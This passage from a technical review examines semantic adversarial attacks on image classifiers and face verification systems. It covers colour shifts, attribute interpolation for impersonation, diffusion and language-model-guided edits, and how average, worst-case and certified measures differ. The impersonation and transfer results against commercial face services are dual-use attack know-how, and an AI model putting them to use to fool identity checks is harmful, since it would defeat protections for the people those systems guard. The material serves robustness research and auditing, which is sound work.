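where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any pixel, and $c$ depends on the patterns and on how strongly the classifier responds to them. The bound holds as long as $kc\varepsilon$ is no larger than $m$.

A simpler case shows why the error rate would rise with $k$, which a rising ceiling alone doesn't prove. If $m = 3$, $\sigma = 1$, and each attribute can independently shift the sum by up to 0.5, then one attribute can reduce the average distance to 2.5, and some permitted edit gives a wrong label on about 0.6% of pictures. That share rises to about 16% with four attributes and 50% with six. An attribute whose pattern has no effect on the sum doesn't raise the error rate, however far the attacker can move it.

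### Random colour shifts

An attack can find a label-flipping edit by random search, with very little information. The attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) changed only two numbers per picture. One shifted the hue of every pixel by the same amount around the colour wheel, and the other made all the colours stronger or weaker. Brightness stayed the same, so the shapes remained recognisable. The attack tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, starting with hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in colour strength, and stopped at the first wrong label.

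Changing the colours of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, lowered the accuracy of the network VGG16 from 93.6% to 5.7%. Another network, trained to resist small pixel changes, had almost no protection against the colour changes, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 trained on randomly recoloured images kept an accuracy of 69.1%.

The first random hue shift made VGG16 misclassify more than 14% of pictures. If every picture had a 14% chance of being misclassified at each trial, only about 5% would still be classified correctly after 20 trials. But 5.7% were still classified correctly after 1,000 trials, so some pictures are far more resistant than others.

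### Interpolating features

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) let their search adjust many more numbers. They attacked face verification systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. The attack aimed to make the system accept an edited photograph of one person as showing a specific other person.

The method starts with an ordinary edit, such as a change from black to blonde hair. The first half of the editor turns a picture $x$ and a set of attributes into a feature map, a three-dimensional grid of numbers, and the second half turns the feature map back into a picture. If $E$ is the first half, $\mathbf{c}$ the original attributes and $\mathbf{c}'$ the new ones, the attack mixes the two feature maps:

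$$\mathbf{f}^* = \boldsymbol{\beta} \odot E(x, \mathbf{c}) + (1 - \boldsymbol{\beta}) \odot E(x, \mathbf{c}')$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of the map has its own weight between 0 and 1 in $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and gradient steps adjust all the weights together. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights keeps the image smooth.

The researchers tested 1,280 people and 17 attributes, and counted an attack as successful if any of the 17 edits worked. At a threshold where the system would wrongly accept one pair of strangers in a thousand, the success rate was close to 100%. When they adjusted only the attribute's value, a single number, it fell to 0.08%, or about one person in 1,280. This task is harder than Joshi's, because impersonating a chosen person takes more than pushing a face across the boundary between two categories. Still, the contrast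 suggests that most of the attack's success depended on the extra weights. An image made with those weights need not look like any setting of a simple hair-colour slider.

The edited pictures also fooled two commercial services that were not used in the search. Qiu and colleagues created the pictures against their own network and then submitted them to Face++, which accepted 67.69%, and AliYun, which accepted 36.50%.

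### Diffusion-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers, like auditors, have turned to diffusion models, which aren't limited to faces or to a fixed list of attributes. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts eighteen papers that use them against image classifiers. One common method converts a photograph into the diffusion model's latent code and changes the code, while another steers each denoising step towards an image the classifier gets wrong. One of the attacks adjusts several semantic attributes at once inside the diffusion model. Diffusion models give the attacker less control over what else changes, and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) notes that attacks on latent codes often fail to preserve the original image's content.

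The newest attacks can also search with written instructions. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) combines a language model with a diffusion-type image editor. For each photograph, the language model proposes one new background, one change of weather and one change of material or colour. The editor carries out each instruction, and the attack computes the margin from the classifier's scores. The language model then writes variations on the most damaging instruction and avoids what the others had in common. The attack also joins instructions and keeps a combination only if it raises the margin. When the classifier makes a mistake, the language model compares the original and edited pictures and rejects the edit if the main object has changed or the result looks implausible.

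The attack may query the classifier at most 100 times per picture. For each of six classifiers, the table gives the attack's success rate on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and the success rate of the best earlier query-based attack.

| Classifier | Success rate | Average queries when successful | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.10% | 9.10 | 82.62% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.22% | 13.76 | 49.39% |
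| Swin | 89.34% | 12.76 | 23.93% |
| DeiT | 88.03% | 11.73 | 26.59% |
| ViM | 90.90% | 11.23 | 32.12% |
| MambaVision | 77.90% | 14.48 | 20.85% |

These query counts are much lower than before. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an earlier attack through a face generator that needed up to 20,000 queries, although its task was harder because it had access only to labels and had to produce a specific wrong one. The table's comparison is also uneven, because most of the earlier attacks make small pixel changes, while Song and colleagues can replace the whole background. Their success therefore reflects a much larger set of possible edits as well as a better search.

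Some of the instructions also work on other pictures. Instructions found by attacking Swin, when applied unchanged to new photographs of the same categories, produced error rates of 36.68% on Swin and 49.45% on ResNet-50. An attacker could do part of the searching once and reuse the result.

Chen and colleagues instead adjust the latent code during denoising, guided by the classifier's scores. With 720 queries per picture, they reduced average accuracy across eleven classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack built on a substitute model. Their edits aren't defined by named attributes, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to background, colour or any other feature. They also tested a stronger version that steers the picture towards the second-ranked category. This can add features of that category, and if enough appear, the classifier's new label may be correct.

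### What a success or a failure proves

A successful attack proves that at least one edit to the picture flips the classifier's label, no matter how the attacker found the edit or how rare it is. The proof holds only if the edit belongs to the stated family and the picture's true label stays the same. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) makes the second condition precise by requiring that people's most common label for the edited picture match their most common label for the original.

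The attack on the male/female classifier is allowed to add a moustache. If most people would call the edited face a man's, then "male" is the correct label and the attack has not found a mistake. In the attack with written instructions, the language model that writes the instructions also checks whether the edit has changed the correct label.

An edit can also be obvious without changing the image's true label. Fazlija and colleagues showed 346 people pictures from three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks, mixed with untouched photographs, and asked them to rate each one from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). Images from all six attacks scored clearly below the real photographs. Those from the random hue and saturation attack averaged −1.06, against 0.92 for the real photographs in the same test. Obvious edits are a problem for an attacker who must avoid suspicion,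 but the researchers didn't ask whether the true label had changed, so their results don't invalidate the attacks as evidence of vulnerability.

A failed attack proves much less. If $S$ is the set of edits that the search tried and $A$ is the whole family, then for every picture

$$\min_{e \in S}\mathbf{1}\big[y(e(x)) = t(x)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{e \in A}\mathbf{1}\big[y(e(x)) = t(x)\big]$$

because the family may contain a damaging edit that the search missed. Averaged over pictures, this means that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Ten random edits per picture would leave classifier P from the earlier example with an accuracy of about 60%, although its worst-case accuracy is zero.

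The measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Fazlija's team ran six attacks on the same 2,966 photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. The hue and saturation attack succeeded on 14.2% of the photographs, and *Natural Color Fool* succeeded on 92.2%. A tester who had run only the first might have reported that the classifier withstands colour changes 86% of the time. The two attacks allow different colour changes, so the first may have found every successful edit in its own family, but its result is still a poor guide to colour changes in general. When several attacks search the same family, the tester can tighten the upper bound on worst-case accuracy by counting a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack.

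Accuracy under attack is guaranteed to be an upper bound on worst-case accuracy only if every successful edit preserves the true label. Suppose an attack reduces accuracy to 10%, and a human check finds that a fifth of the successful edits changed the true label. Those edits account for 18% of the pictures, which may have no valid edit that flips the prediction, so worst-case accuracy could be as high as 28%.

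### What a certified guarantee adds

A certificate is a proof that no edit in the family changes the classifier's label for a given picture. The share of pictures that are correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. If a tester certifies 40% of pictures, all correctly labelled, and the best attack leaves 70% correct, worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 70%.

For a finite family of edits, testing every one is enough to find any that flips the label. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 rotations and shifts on each picture, which shows whether any of those edits flips the label but leaves the angles between them untested. To rule out a flip at those angles, a tester needs a proven limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose it changes by at most 0.1 per degree of rotation, and the tester has checked every second degree. No angle is more than one degree from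 a tested one, so if the right category leads by more than 0.1 at every tested angle, no angle in between can flip the label.

Joshi and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers is a guarantee of this type, although it applies to a population of pictures rather than to each one. In the simplified case with four attributes, the formula gives an error of at most 61%. This guarantees a worst-case accuracy of at least 39%, while the actual worst-case accuracy is 84%. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a loose proof rather than a weak classifier. Tight proofs are harder for semantic edits because they have to account for how each attribute value affects the image editor's output as well as the classifier's.

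Even a perfect certificate covers only the images that the editor can produce. A guarantee for an age slider applies to every setting, but real ageing may change a face in ways the editor never learned.

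## How far apart are the average and worst-case results on the same classifier?

The gap can be very large. Engstrom and colleagues measured average and worst-case accuracy on the same classifiers, pictures and edits. Their handwritten-digit classifier was 94% accurate when each picture received one random edit and 26% accurate when each received its most damaging edit. Other researchers have since found gaps with faces, backgrounds and newer models. Those gaps are harder to interpret because the worst-case search often covers a wider range of edits than the average does, and it sometimes misses damaging edits.

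### One edit family, five tests

Engstrom's team used the rotations of up to 30 degrees and the small shifts described earlier to test three networks from the late 2010s, all with ordinary training. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, one classified CIFAR-10 pictures, and the third was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

The random test applied one random edit to each picture. Worst-of-10 tried ten random edits per picture and kept the one with the highest loss, which rises as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct category. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random starting point, and the grid search tried all 775 combinations of angle and position. The table gives the accuracy in each test.

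| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random edit | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Accuracy is 68 points lower on MNIST, 58 lower on CIFAR-10 and 32 lower on ImageNet under the grid search than under one random edit. The average is also a misleading guide to which network is most vulnerable to an attacker. A random edit lowers the MNIST network's accuracy by 5 points and the ImageNet network's by 13, but the grid search lowers them by 73 and 45.

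Rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, so the classifier might fail because too little of the object is still visible. To check this, the researchers placed each picture on a larger black canvas, where no edit could cut anything off, and trained new networks on the enlarged pictures. A large gap between random edits and grid search remained, so it doesn't depend on cropping. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.23% under random edits and 6.55% under grid search, and on ImageNet it was 46.59% and 15.38%.

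### Some pictures are much more fragile than others

The worst-of-10 results also show how evenly the failures are spread. For a given picture, let $q$ be the share of permitted edits under which the classifier is right. Accuracy under one random edit is the average of $q$ over pictures. A picture survives worst-of-10 only if the classifier is right under all ten independent draws, which happens with probability $q^{10}$. Worst-of-10 accuracy therefore has to lie within these limits, apart from sampling error:

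$$\big(\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^{10} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[q^{10}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[q]$$

Accuracy is at the lower limit if every picture is equally likely to fail under a random edit. It is at the upper limit if each picture either survives every edit or fails under every edit, because drawing more edits then doesn't change the result.

| | If all pictures were equally fragile | Observed worst-of-10 | If each picture always passed or always failed |
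|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.2% | 73.3% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7% | 20.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.0% | 47.8% | 63.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figure in the first column is $0.6093^{10}$, and the ImageNet figure is $0.6339^{10}$. The observed values are far higher, so the failures are concentrated in some images.

Part of this concentration comes from pictures that are mislabelled even without an edit. The ImageNet network mislabels 24% of unedited pictures, and it will probably mislabel most of those after an edit too. Suppose it gets all of them wrong under every edit, and the remaining 76% are equally fragile. Each of that 76% then has a $0.6339/0.7596$, or 83%, chance of being labelled correctly after one random edit. Worst-of-10 accuracy would be $0.7596 \times 0.8345^{10}$, or about 12%. The same calculation gives 1.4% for CIFAR-10. Both figures are well below the observed 47.8% and 20.1%,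 so the pictures that the network labels correctly before editing must also differ a lot in how fragile they are.

Engstrom's team counted how many grid edits fooled the network on each picture. For about 10% of the MNIST pictures that the network had originally labelled correctly, at least a fifth of the grid edits fooled it. Those pictures alone contribute at least 2 percentage points ($10\% \times 20\%$) of the 5.8% average error under random edits, or at least a third of the total.

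Yet the concentration is far from complete. About 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures survive ten random edits, but only 3% survive the whole grid. Many pictures must therefore have only a few damaging edits, which ten random draws tend to miss. If one edit in a hundred fools the classifier, ten draws will miss it about 90% of the time. A larger share of ImageNet pictures, 31%, survive every edit in the grid.

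### A weak search can hide most of the gap

The gradient search lowered accuracy no more than a single random edit did on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.69% under the gradient search, 60.93% under one random edit, and 2.80% under the grid search. A tester who used only the gradient search would have concluded that average and worst-case accuracy were about the same.

The gradient search had stalled. When Engstrom's team plotted the loss against angle and position for a few images, they found many small peaks where such a search could get stuck. Ten random draws cover more of the range of angles and positions.

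Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) trained their own networks for a follow-up with the same range of edits, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 92.11% accurate on unedited pictures and 9.52% accurate under grid search. The grid-search accuracy is more than three times the earlier network's 2.80%, but both networks misclassified more than 90% of pictures under grid search. An ordinary network for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, fell from 95.48% to 18.85%.

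Yang and colleagues also checked whether 775 edits are enough to approximate the worst case. For three CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained to resist rotations and shifts, a grid of 7,500 edits lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, so the original grid comes close to the worst case, at least for networks of this kind. The gradient search again missed most of the accuracy loss. One network scored 88.84% under gradient search and 64.26% under the grid.

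### Random and searched edits to faces

A grid is practical for an angle and two shifts, but not for six facial attributes. Joshi and colleagues instead compared their gradient search over attribute settings with worst-of-10, using the same face editors. The table shows the accuracy of their male/female classifier on 500 faces. The first three rows use single-attribute editors, the next two use chains of them, and the last two use AttGAN, which changes many attributes at once.

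| Attributes the test could change | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses, age and nose shape (chain) | 18% | 55.6% |
| Age, nose shape and eye shape (chain) | 20% | 93% |
| Five attributes (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

For single attributes, the gradient search does far more damage than the worst of ten random trials, and it ranks the attributes differently. Nose shape is the most damaging attribute under the search and eyeglasses the least, while in the random test eyeglasses are the most damaging and age the least. Eyeglasses and nose shape differ by only one point in the random test, which is five faces, too few to matter. The reversal between eyeglasses and age is better supported, since age edits leave 35 more faces correctly labelled than eyeglasses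 edits in the random test but 85 fewer under the search.

An editor could produce this pattern if most age settings were harmless but a small part of the range, perhaps near its ends, fooled the classifier on many faces. Random sampling would seldom pick those settings, but a gradient-based search could find them.

Worst-of-10 is a harsher measure than an average, so the gap between search and average is wider than the table suggests. The limits on $q$ also imply that if worst-of-10 accuracy is $W$, accuracy under one random edit lies between $W$ and $W^{1/10}$. That gives 89% to 98.8% for eyeglasses, 96% to 99.6% for age and 90% to 99.0% for nose shape. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the table which attribute lowers accuracy most on average. But a single random change of nose shape leaves accuracy at 90% or more, compared with 14% under the search.

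Random age edits may not have lowered the classifier's accuracy. The paper gives two figures for normal accuracy, and the lower one, 95.6%, is about the same as the 96% under ten random age edits. If the higher figure is right, those edits lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

The two chains of editors differ in the opposite way. Accuracy under the search is almost the same for both, 18% and 20%, but under worst-of-10 it is 55.6% for one and 93% for the other. Damaging edits must be much easier to find by chance in the chain with 55.6% accuracy. An auditor comparing only the search results would miss that difference.

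Joshi's team repeated the comparison on a classifier that predicts age and got similar results. Edits to gender left accuracy at 61% under the search and 93% under the worst of 10 random trials, while edits to eyeglasses left it at 70% and 87%. Gender edits therefore did more damage than eyeglasses edits under the search, but less under random trials.

In the five-attribute AttGAN test, the search only lowered accuracy to 70.4%, while ten random trials per face lowered it to 32.8%. Both covered the same family of edits, so worst-case accuracy can't be above 32.8%, and the search missed more than half of the faces that a permitted edit could cause the classifier to misclassify. The search may have stalled, as the gradient search did with rotations, but the paper doesn't investigate why it did so poorly.

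Adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute seemed to make the attack much stronger, but accuracy under worst-of-10 rose from 32.8% to 40.4%. An extra attribute can't raise worst-case accuracy, so the true worst-case accuracy with six attributes is also at most 32.8%. Most of the apparent effect of eyebrows probably comes from how badly the search performed without them.

### Guided and unguided backgrounds

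*ImageNet-E* makes a similar comparison with backgrounds. Li and colleagues used a diffusion model to redraw the backgrounds of 4,352 animal pictures while keeping the animals in place. They made one version with random backgrounds, another by steering the model towards complex textures without using a classifier, and a third by steering it towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the networks lost, and the mean loss for all 14 networks in the main comparison other than two versions of CLIP.

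| Network | Complex texture | Random background | Guided by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 29.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.71 | 15.64 | 34.88 |
| ViT-S | 8.98 | 13.06 | 31.12 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4.86 | 6.04 | 16.49 |
| Mean of 14 networks | 8.5 | 11.2 | 26.4 |

Guided edits lowered accuracy about three times as much as complex textures did. When the diffusion model redrew the images without guidance, these networks' accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points, so flaws in the redrawing itself explain little of the difference.

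The guided figures are still not worst-case results, because the guidance came from one separate classifier and did not adapt to each network under test. The method also produced only one picture per original instead of searching until a network failed. A search aimed at each network would probably find more errors.

In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) ran such a search against ResNet-50. They first had a diffusion model draw new backgrounds from automatic captions of the original pictures. They then adjusted the model's latent code and its encoding of the caption for 30 steps to raise ResNet-50's loss. On 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50 was 98.5% accurate before editing, 93.9% with the caption backgrounds and 2.0% with the backgrounds found by the search. The latter also cut the average accuracy of six other networks to about 25%, even though the search never used those networks.

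This 92-point gap overstates the effect of searching alone. The caption backgrounds resemble the original scene, but the search could change the background without any set limit, so some of the gap comes from the wider range of edits allowed. Separating that from the effect of searching would require a random sample of everything the search was allowed to produce, which the paper doesn't include.

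The choice of pictures also strongly affects the size of the gap. Malik and colleagues applied the *ImageNet-E* edits to their own 1,000 pictures and found average drops of 2.5 points with complex textures and 7.5 with guided backgrounds. The guided edits are again three times as damaging, but both drops are less than a third of the original ones. These pictures were already easier because the researchers had selected ones that several classifiers usually got right and in which the object stood out clearly from its background.

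### Do the two measures rank classifiers in the same order?

Average and worst-case results often rank classifiers in broadly the same order. Across the 14 *ImageNet-E* networks, the rank correlation between the drop with complex textures and the drop with guided backgrounds is about 0.85, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. ConvNeXt-B has the smallest drop under both. Some pairs of networks still change places. For example, ResNet-50 has a larger drop than EfficientNet-B0 with complex textures but a smaller one with guided backgrounds.

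The measures agree less when developers have trained a network to withstand certain distortions. Li and colleagues compared seven specially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. Four of them lost less accuracy than the ordinary network on complex textures but more on guided backgrounds. Augmix, which trains on mixtures of distorted pictures, reduced the texture drop from 13.35 to 8.38 points, while the background drop rose slightly, from 29.92 to 30.49. ANT, which trains against noise, reduced the texture drop by 1.4 points and increased the background drop by 5.7.

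Rotations and shifts produce a similar result. Engstrom and colleagues trained one of their ImageNet networks on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Its accuracy under a random edit was 68.60%, which was 5 points above the ordinary network's and higher than its own 65.96% on unedited pictures. Under the grid search, its accuracy was 32.90%, only 1.5 points above the ordinary network's. A sampling audit would have found no loss of accuracy from rotations and shifts, although for about half of the pictures the network classified correctly, the grid contained an edit that made it answer incorrectly.

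Training on the worst of ten random edits worked much better than training on single random edits. Accuracy was 73.19% under a random edit, about 5 points higher, and 52.76% in the worst case found by the grid search, about 20 points higher.

Two classifiers can also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist small pixel changes was less accurate than the ordinary network under a random edit (58.33% against 60.93%) but more accurate under the grid search (6.02% against 2.80%). Neither would be safe against an attacker, so this reversal matters less in practice than the ones in *ImageNet-E*.

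A reversal may also come from how the testers ran the search. In *ObjectCompose*, ResNet-152 was the most accurate of seven networks with caption backgrounds, at 94.5%, and the second least accurate with searched ones, at 14.0%. But the search followed ResNet-50's gradients, and ResNet-152 is a deeper network of the same design, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes. A search guided by a different network might produce a different ranking. To compare several classifiers' vulnerability fairly, a tester would have to run the same search against each one.

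### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent paired measurements mostly concern vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model of this type, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers applied a fixed set of edits and recorded how often each edit changed the answer, as well as the share of pictures for which at least one edit did. They chose most edits without regard to the model's answers, but text suggesting an answer always named a different one from the one the model had given.

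| Edit | Flip rate per edit | Pictures flipped at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Text suggesting an answer | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| All edits together | 7.9% | 37.6% |

For all edits together, the worst-case figure is almost five times the average. The edits again rank differently on the two measures. Rotations flip answers about twice as often as shifts, but the two affect almost the same share of pictures. Scaling flips answers more often than shifting but affects fewer than half as many pictures.

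Part of this gap comes from the number of edits the researchers tried. Trying more shifts gives each picture more chances to flip, and with only one scaling edit per picture, the average and worst-case figures for scaling would be equal. The share of pictures flipped at least once is therefore comparable between edit types only if the tester tries the same number of each.

A flip in this test can also correct a mistake. The model answered only 61.7% of the questions correctly before any edit, and shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. The 37.6% therefore measures how often the model's answer is unstable, and edits cause errors on a smaller share of pictures.

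*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found the same broad pattern in several other vision-language models. A minority of edits changed the answer, but a much larger share of pictures had at least one edit that did.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) searches for hard images using one weak image classifier, ResNet-50, and tests stronger classifiers on them. A language model adds a detail to a caption, such as a new background or a second object, and an image generator draws the result. An object detector rejects pictures in which it can't find the labelled object. The search then keeps the caption whose picture gives ResNet-50 the highest loss and adds another detail to it in the next round.

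Accuracy on the resulting pictures was about 45% lower than on the original photographs. All eight stronger networks also lost accuracy, including recent designs such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, so damage found with a 2015 network carries over to much newer ones. However, the comparison is between real photographs and pictures drawn entirely from captions. The 45% drop therefore combines the effects of redrawing, the added details and the search, and can't measure the gap between average and worst case.

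## How can an audit that optimises its edits overstate dependence?

Some audits search for a damaging edit to each picture, as an attacker would, then average the results over many pictures and report a sensitivity score for each attribute. On a chart, these scores look just like the mean absolute effects from a sampling audit, but they are usually larger, partly because of the search itself.

Two methods from Carnegie Mellon University, both published in 2023, optimise their edits. Semantic Image Attack (SIA) scores an attribute by how far the search moved it. Zero-shot Model Diagnosis (ZOOM) scores it by how much the classifier's output changed by the end of the search. Both scores can help identify attributes worth examining, but neither estimates how much an attribute usually affects the classifier's output.

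### Choosing an edit before averaging

Let $D(x, e)$ be the distance that edit $e$ moves the score of picture $x$ towards the wrong label. For any classifier and any edit family,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_e D(x, e)\big] \;\ge\; \max_e \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(x, e)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[D(x, e)\big]$$

The left-hand side uses the most damaging edit for each picture. The middle term uses the single edit that does the most damage on average across all the pictures, and the right-hand side is the average over sampled edits.

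Suppose that changing the hair colour has no effect on a smile detector on average. Each edit also makes small accidental changes, such as a shifted shadow, which move the score at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from edit to edit, an auditor who keeps the most damaging of several trials will get these results:

| Random edits per picture | Expected change under the most damaging edit | Flip rate for faces 0.1 from the threshold |
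|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.077 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.125 | 90% |

Hair colour has a mean effect of zero in every row. The mean absolute effect of one random edit is about 0.04, because accidental changes in either direction count towards it. The largest effect in 100 trials is about three times this typical change.

Testing more pictures doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 pictures and 100 trials on each, the 95% margin of error is only about 0.001, but the interval is centred on 0.125. If the auditor instead tries 100 edits, averages the effect of each over all 1,000 pictures and then keeps the largest average, the expected result is about 0.004. The accidental changes differ from picture to picture, so averaging before choosing the worst edit mostly cancels them.

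Real edits are rarely independent, since two nearly identical shades of brown tend to have nearly identical effects. This similarity reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. If every pair of edits to a picture has a correlation of 0.5, the expected results fall to 0.054 for ten trials and 0.089 for 100.

Searching can also raise the score when there is no noise. If the effect is proportional to the strength of the edit, as in the earlier example, a successful search will always select full strength. The resulting score is twice the mean absolute effect of edits with uniformly drawn strengths, so it is correct for the strongest edit but overstates the effect of a typical one.

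The same goes for the 0.125 in the hair-colour example. If the classifier and the editor give the same output every time, the chosen edits do move the scores that far, and an attacker could use them. Reading 0.125 as the usual effect of hair colour, however, overstates the dependence. If the editor makes different accidental changes on each run, as a diffusion model can, even the chosen edits will tend to lose their effect when the auditor runs them again.

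*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a related problem in decision analysis. Analysts rank options by estimated value, but the estimates contain errors, so the top-ranked option is often one whose value they have overestimated. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed some of the simulated figures but confirmed that the overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

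An auditor makes this kind of selection when singling out the attribute with the highest score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies the case where all candidates are equally good, so any apparent advantage comes from selection. The first quarter of the observations produces half of the total bias, so the total grows with the square root of the number of observations. The bias in the average therefore halves when the auditor tests four times as many pictures, but the bias from choosing a separate edit for each picture stays the same however many pictures there are.

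The *ImageNet-E* results for ResNet-50 give an idea of how much the choice of edit can matter for a single attribute in real pictures. If an audit used only the backgrounds that Li and colleagues steered towards making a classifier fail, ResNet-50 would seem more than twice as sensitive to backgrounds as it would in an audit with random ones.

A search may also miss the most damaging edits, as it did in Joshi and colleagues' five-attribute test on faces. The score from an optimised audit can therefore understate the worst case and still overstate the average.

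### SIA scores the distance an attribute moved

*Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses AttGAN, the face editor from the attribute attacks described earlier. AttGAN takes a photograph and 15 attribute values, such as bangs (a fringe), lipstick and pale skin, and rebuilds the face to match them. The paper's method, Semantic Image Attack (SIA), changes these values and the photograph's pixels together in small steps to increase the classifier's loss.

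The attribute part of each step is

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \Pi\big(\mathbf{a}_{i-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope, so it turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. After $T$ steps on each of $N$ pictures, the sensitivity score of attribute $j$ is the average distance it has moved:

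$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big|a^{(p)}_{T,j} - a^{(p)}_{1,j}\big|$$

The classifier's output doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the score only through the directions of the steps, which contain no information about how strongly the classifier responds.

The paper gives a step size of 0.25/255 and 200 steps for its attack tests. An attribute that moves in the same direction at every step travels $200 \times 0.25/255$, or about 0.2. Suppose that the loss rises by 2 for each unit of lipstick and by 0.002 for each unit of brown hair. Both attributes move by 0.2 and get the same sensitivity score, although the lipstick raises the loss by 0.4 and the brown hair by only 0.0004. This is an inference from the published formula, and the researchers did not measure it.

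The formula can also give a strong attribute a low score. If a small amount of lipstick does the most damage and larger amounts do less, the search will reach that small amount in a few steps and then move back and forth around it. The final distance will be short even if the small change was enough to flip the label.

The score also depends on where the attribute values start. They must stay between 0 and 1, so if they start at the recorded labels (0 for absent, 1 for present), each can move in only one direction. About 15% of the faces in the training set have bangs. If only removing bangs does damage, the search can move that attribute on only 15% of such faces, so with the settings above the score can't exceed 0.03. If only adding them does damage, the score can reach 0.17. The second limit is more than five times the first because few faces have bangs, regardless of how strongly the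 classifier reacts to them.

In practice, the scores do differ between attributes. Lipstick and beard scored highest for a classifier that labels faces as male or female, which is plausible. The method tests thousands of faces, and an attribute whose effect has a consistent direction will probably outscore one whose effect changes sign from face to face. The score therefore mainly reflects how consistent an attribute's effect is, rather than how strong it is.

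Luo and colleagues also ran SIA on one attribute at a time, and the most sensitive attributes were much the same as when all 15 moved together. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend entirely on which attributes move at the same time. But the single-attribute version still measures distance, so it can't show whether a large distance goes with a large effect.

### Pixel changes do some of the work

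SIA's pixel changes complicate the score further. The researchers included them because they made the attack more successful and kept the attribute edits from becoming so extreme that they badly distorted the generated face. To see how much each part contributed, they ran the attack with pixel changes alone, attribute changes alone and both. The table gives the success rates for four classifiers.

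| Classifier | Pixels only | Attributes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 1.83% | 32.67% | 68.20% |
| Goatee | 13.58% | 83.59% | 90.51% |
| Age | 6.10% | 90.90% | 90.38% |
| Sideburns | 12.51% | 67.97% | 87.08% |

For eyeglasses, the combined attack succeeded twice as often as the attribute attack, so at least half of its successes were on pictures that the attribute attack failed to flip. Pixel changes alone had almost no effect, so the extra successes came from combining the two. Yet the sensitivity chart scores each attribute by how far it moved and doesn't show how much of the damage depended on the pixel changes.

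This problem doesn't affect every classifier. For the age classifier, adding pixel changes made no real difference, and attributes alone would explain nearly all the flips.

The limit on pixel changes also affected the standard deviation of a classifier's scores across attributes. The researchers suggested that a lower value means a less biased classifier, since an unbiased one should be equally sensitive to every attribute. For an ordinary eyeglasses classifier, raising the limit from 1.5/255 to 4/255 increased the value from 0.1145 to 0.1419. The stronger attack therefore made the same classifier look about a quarter more biased.

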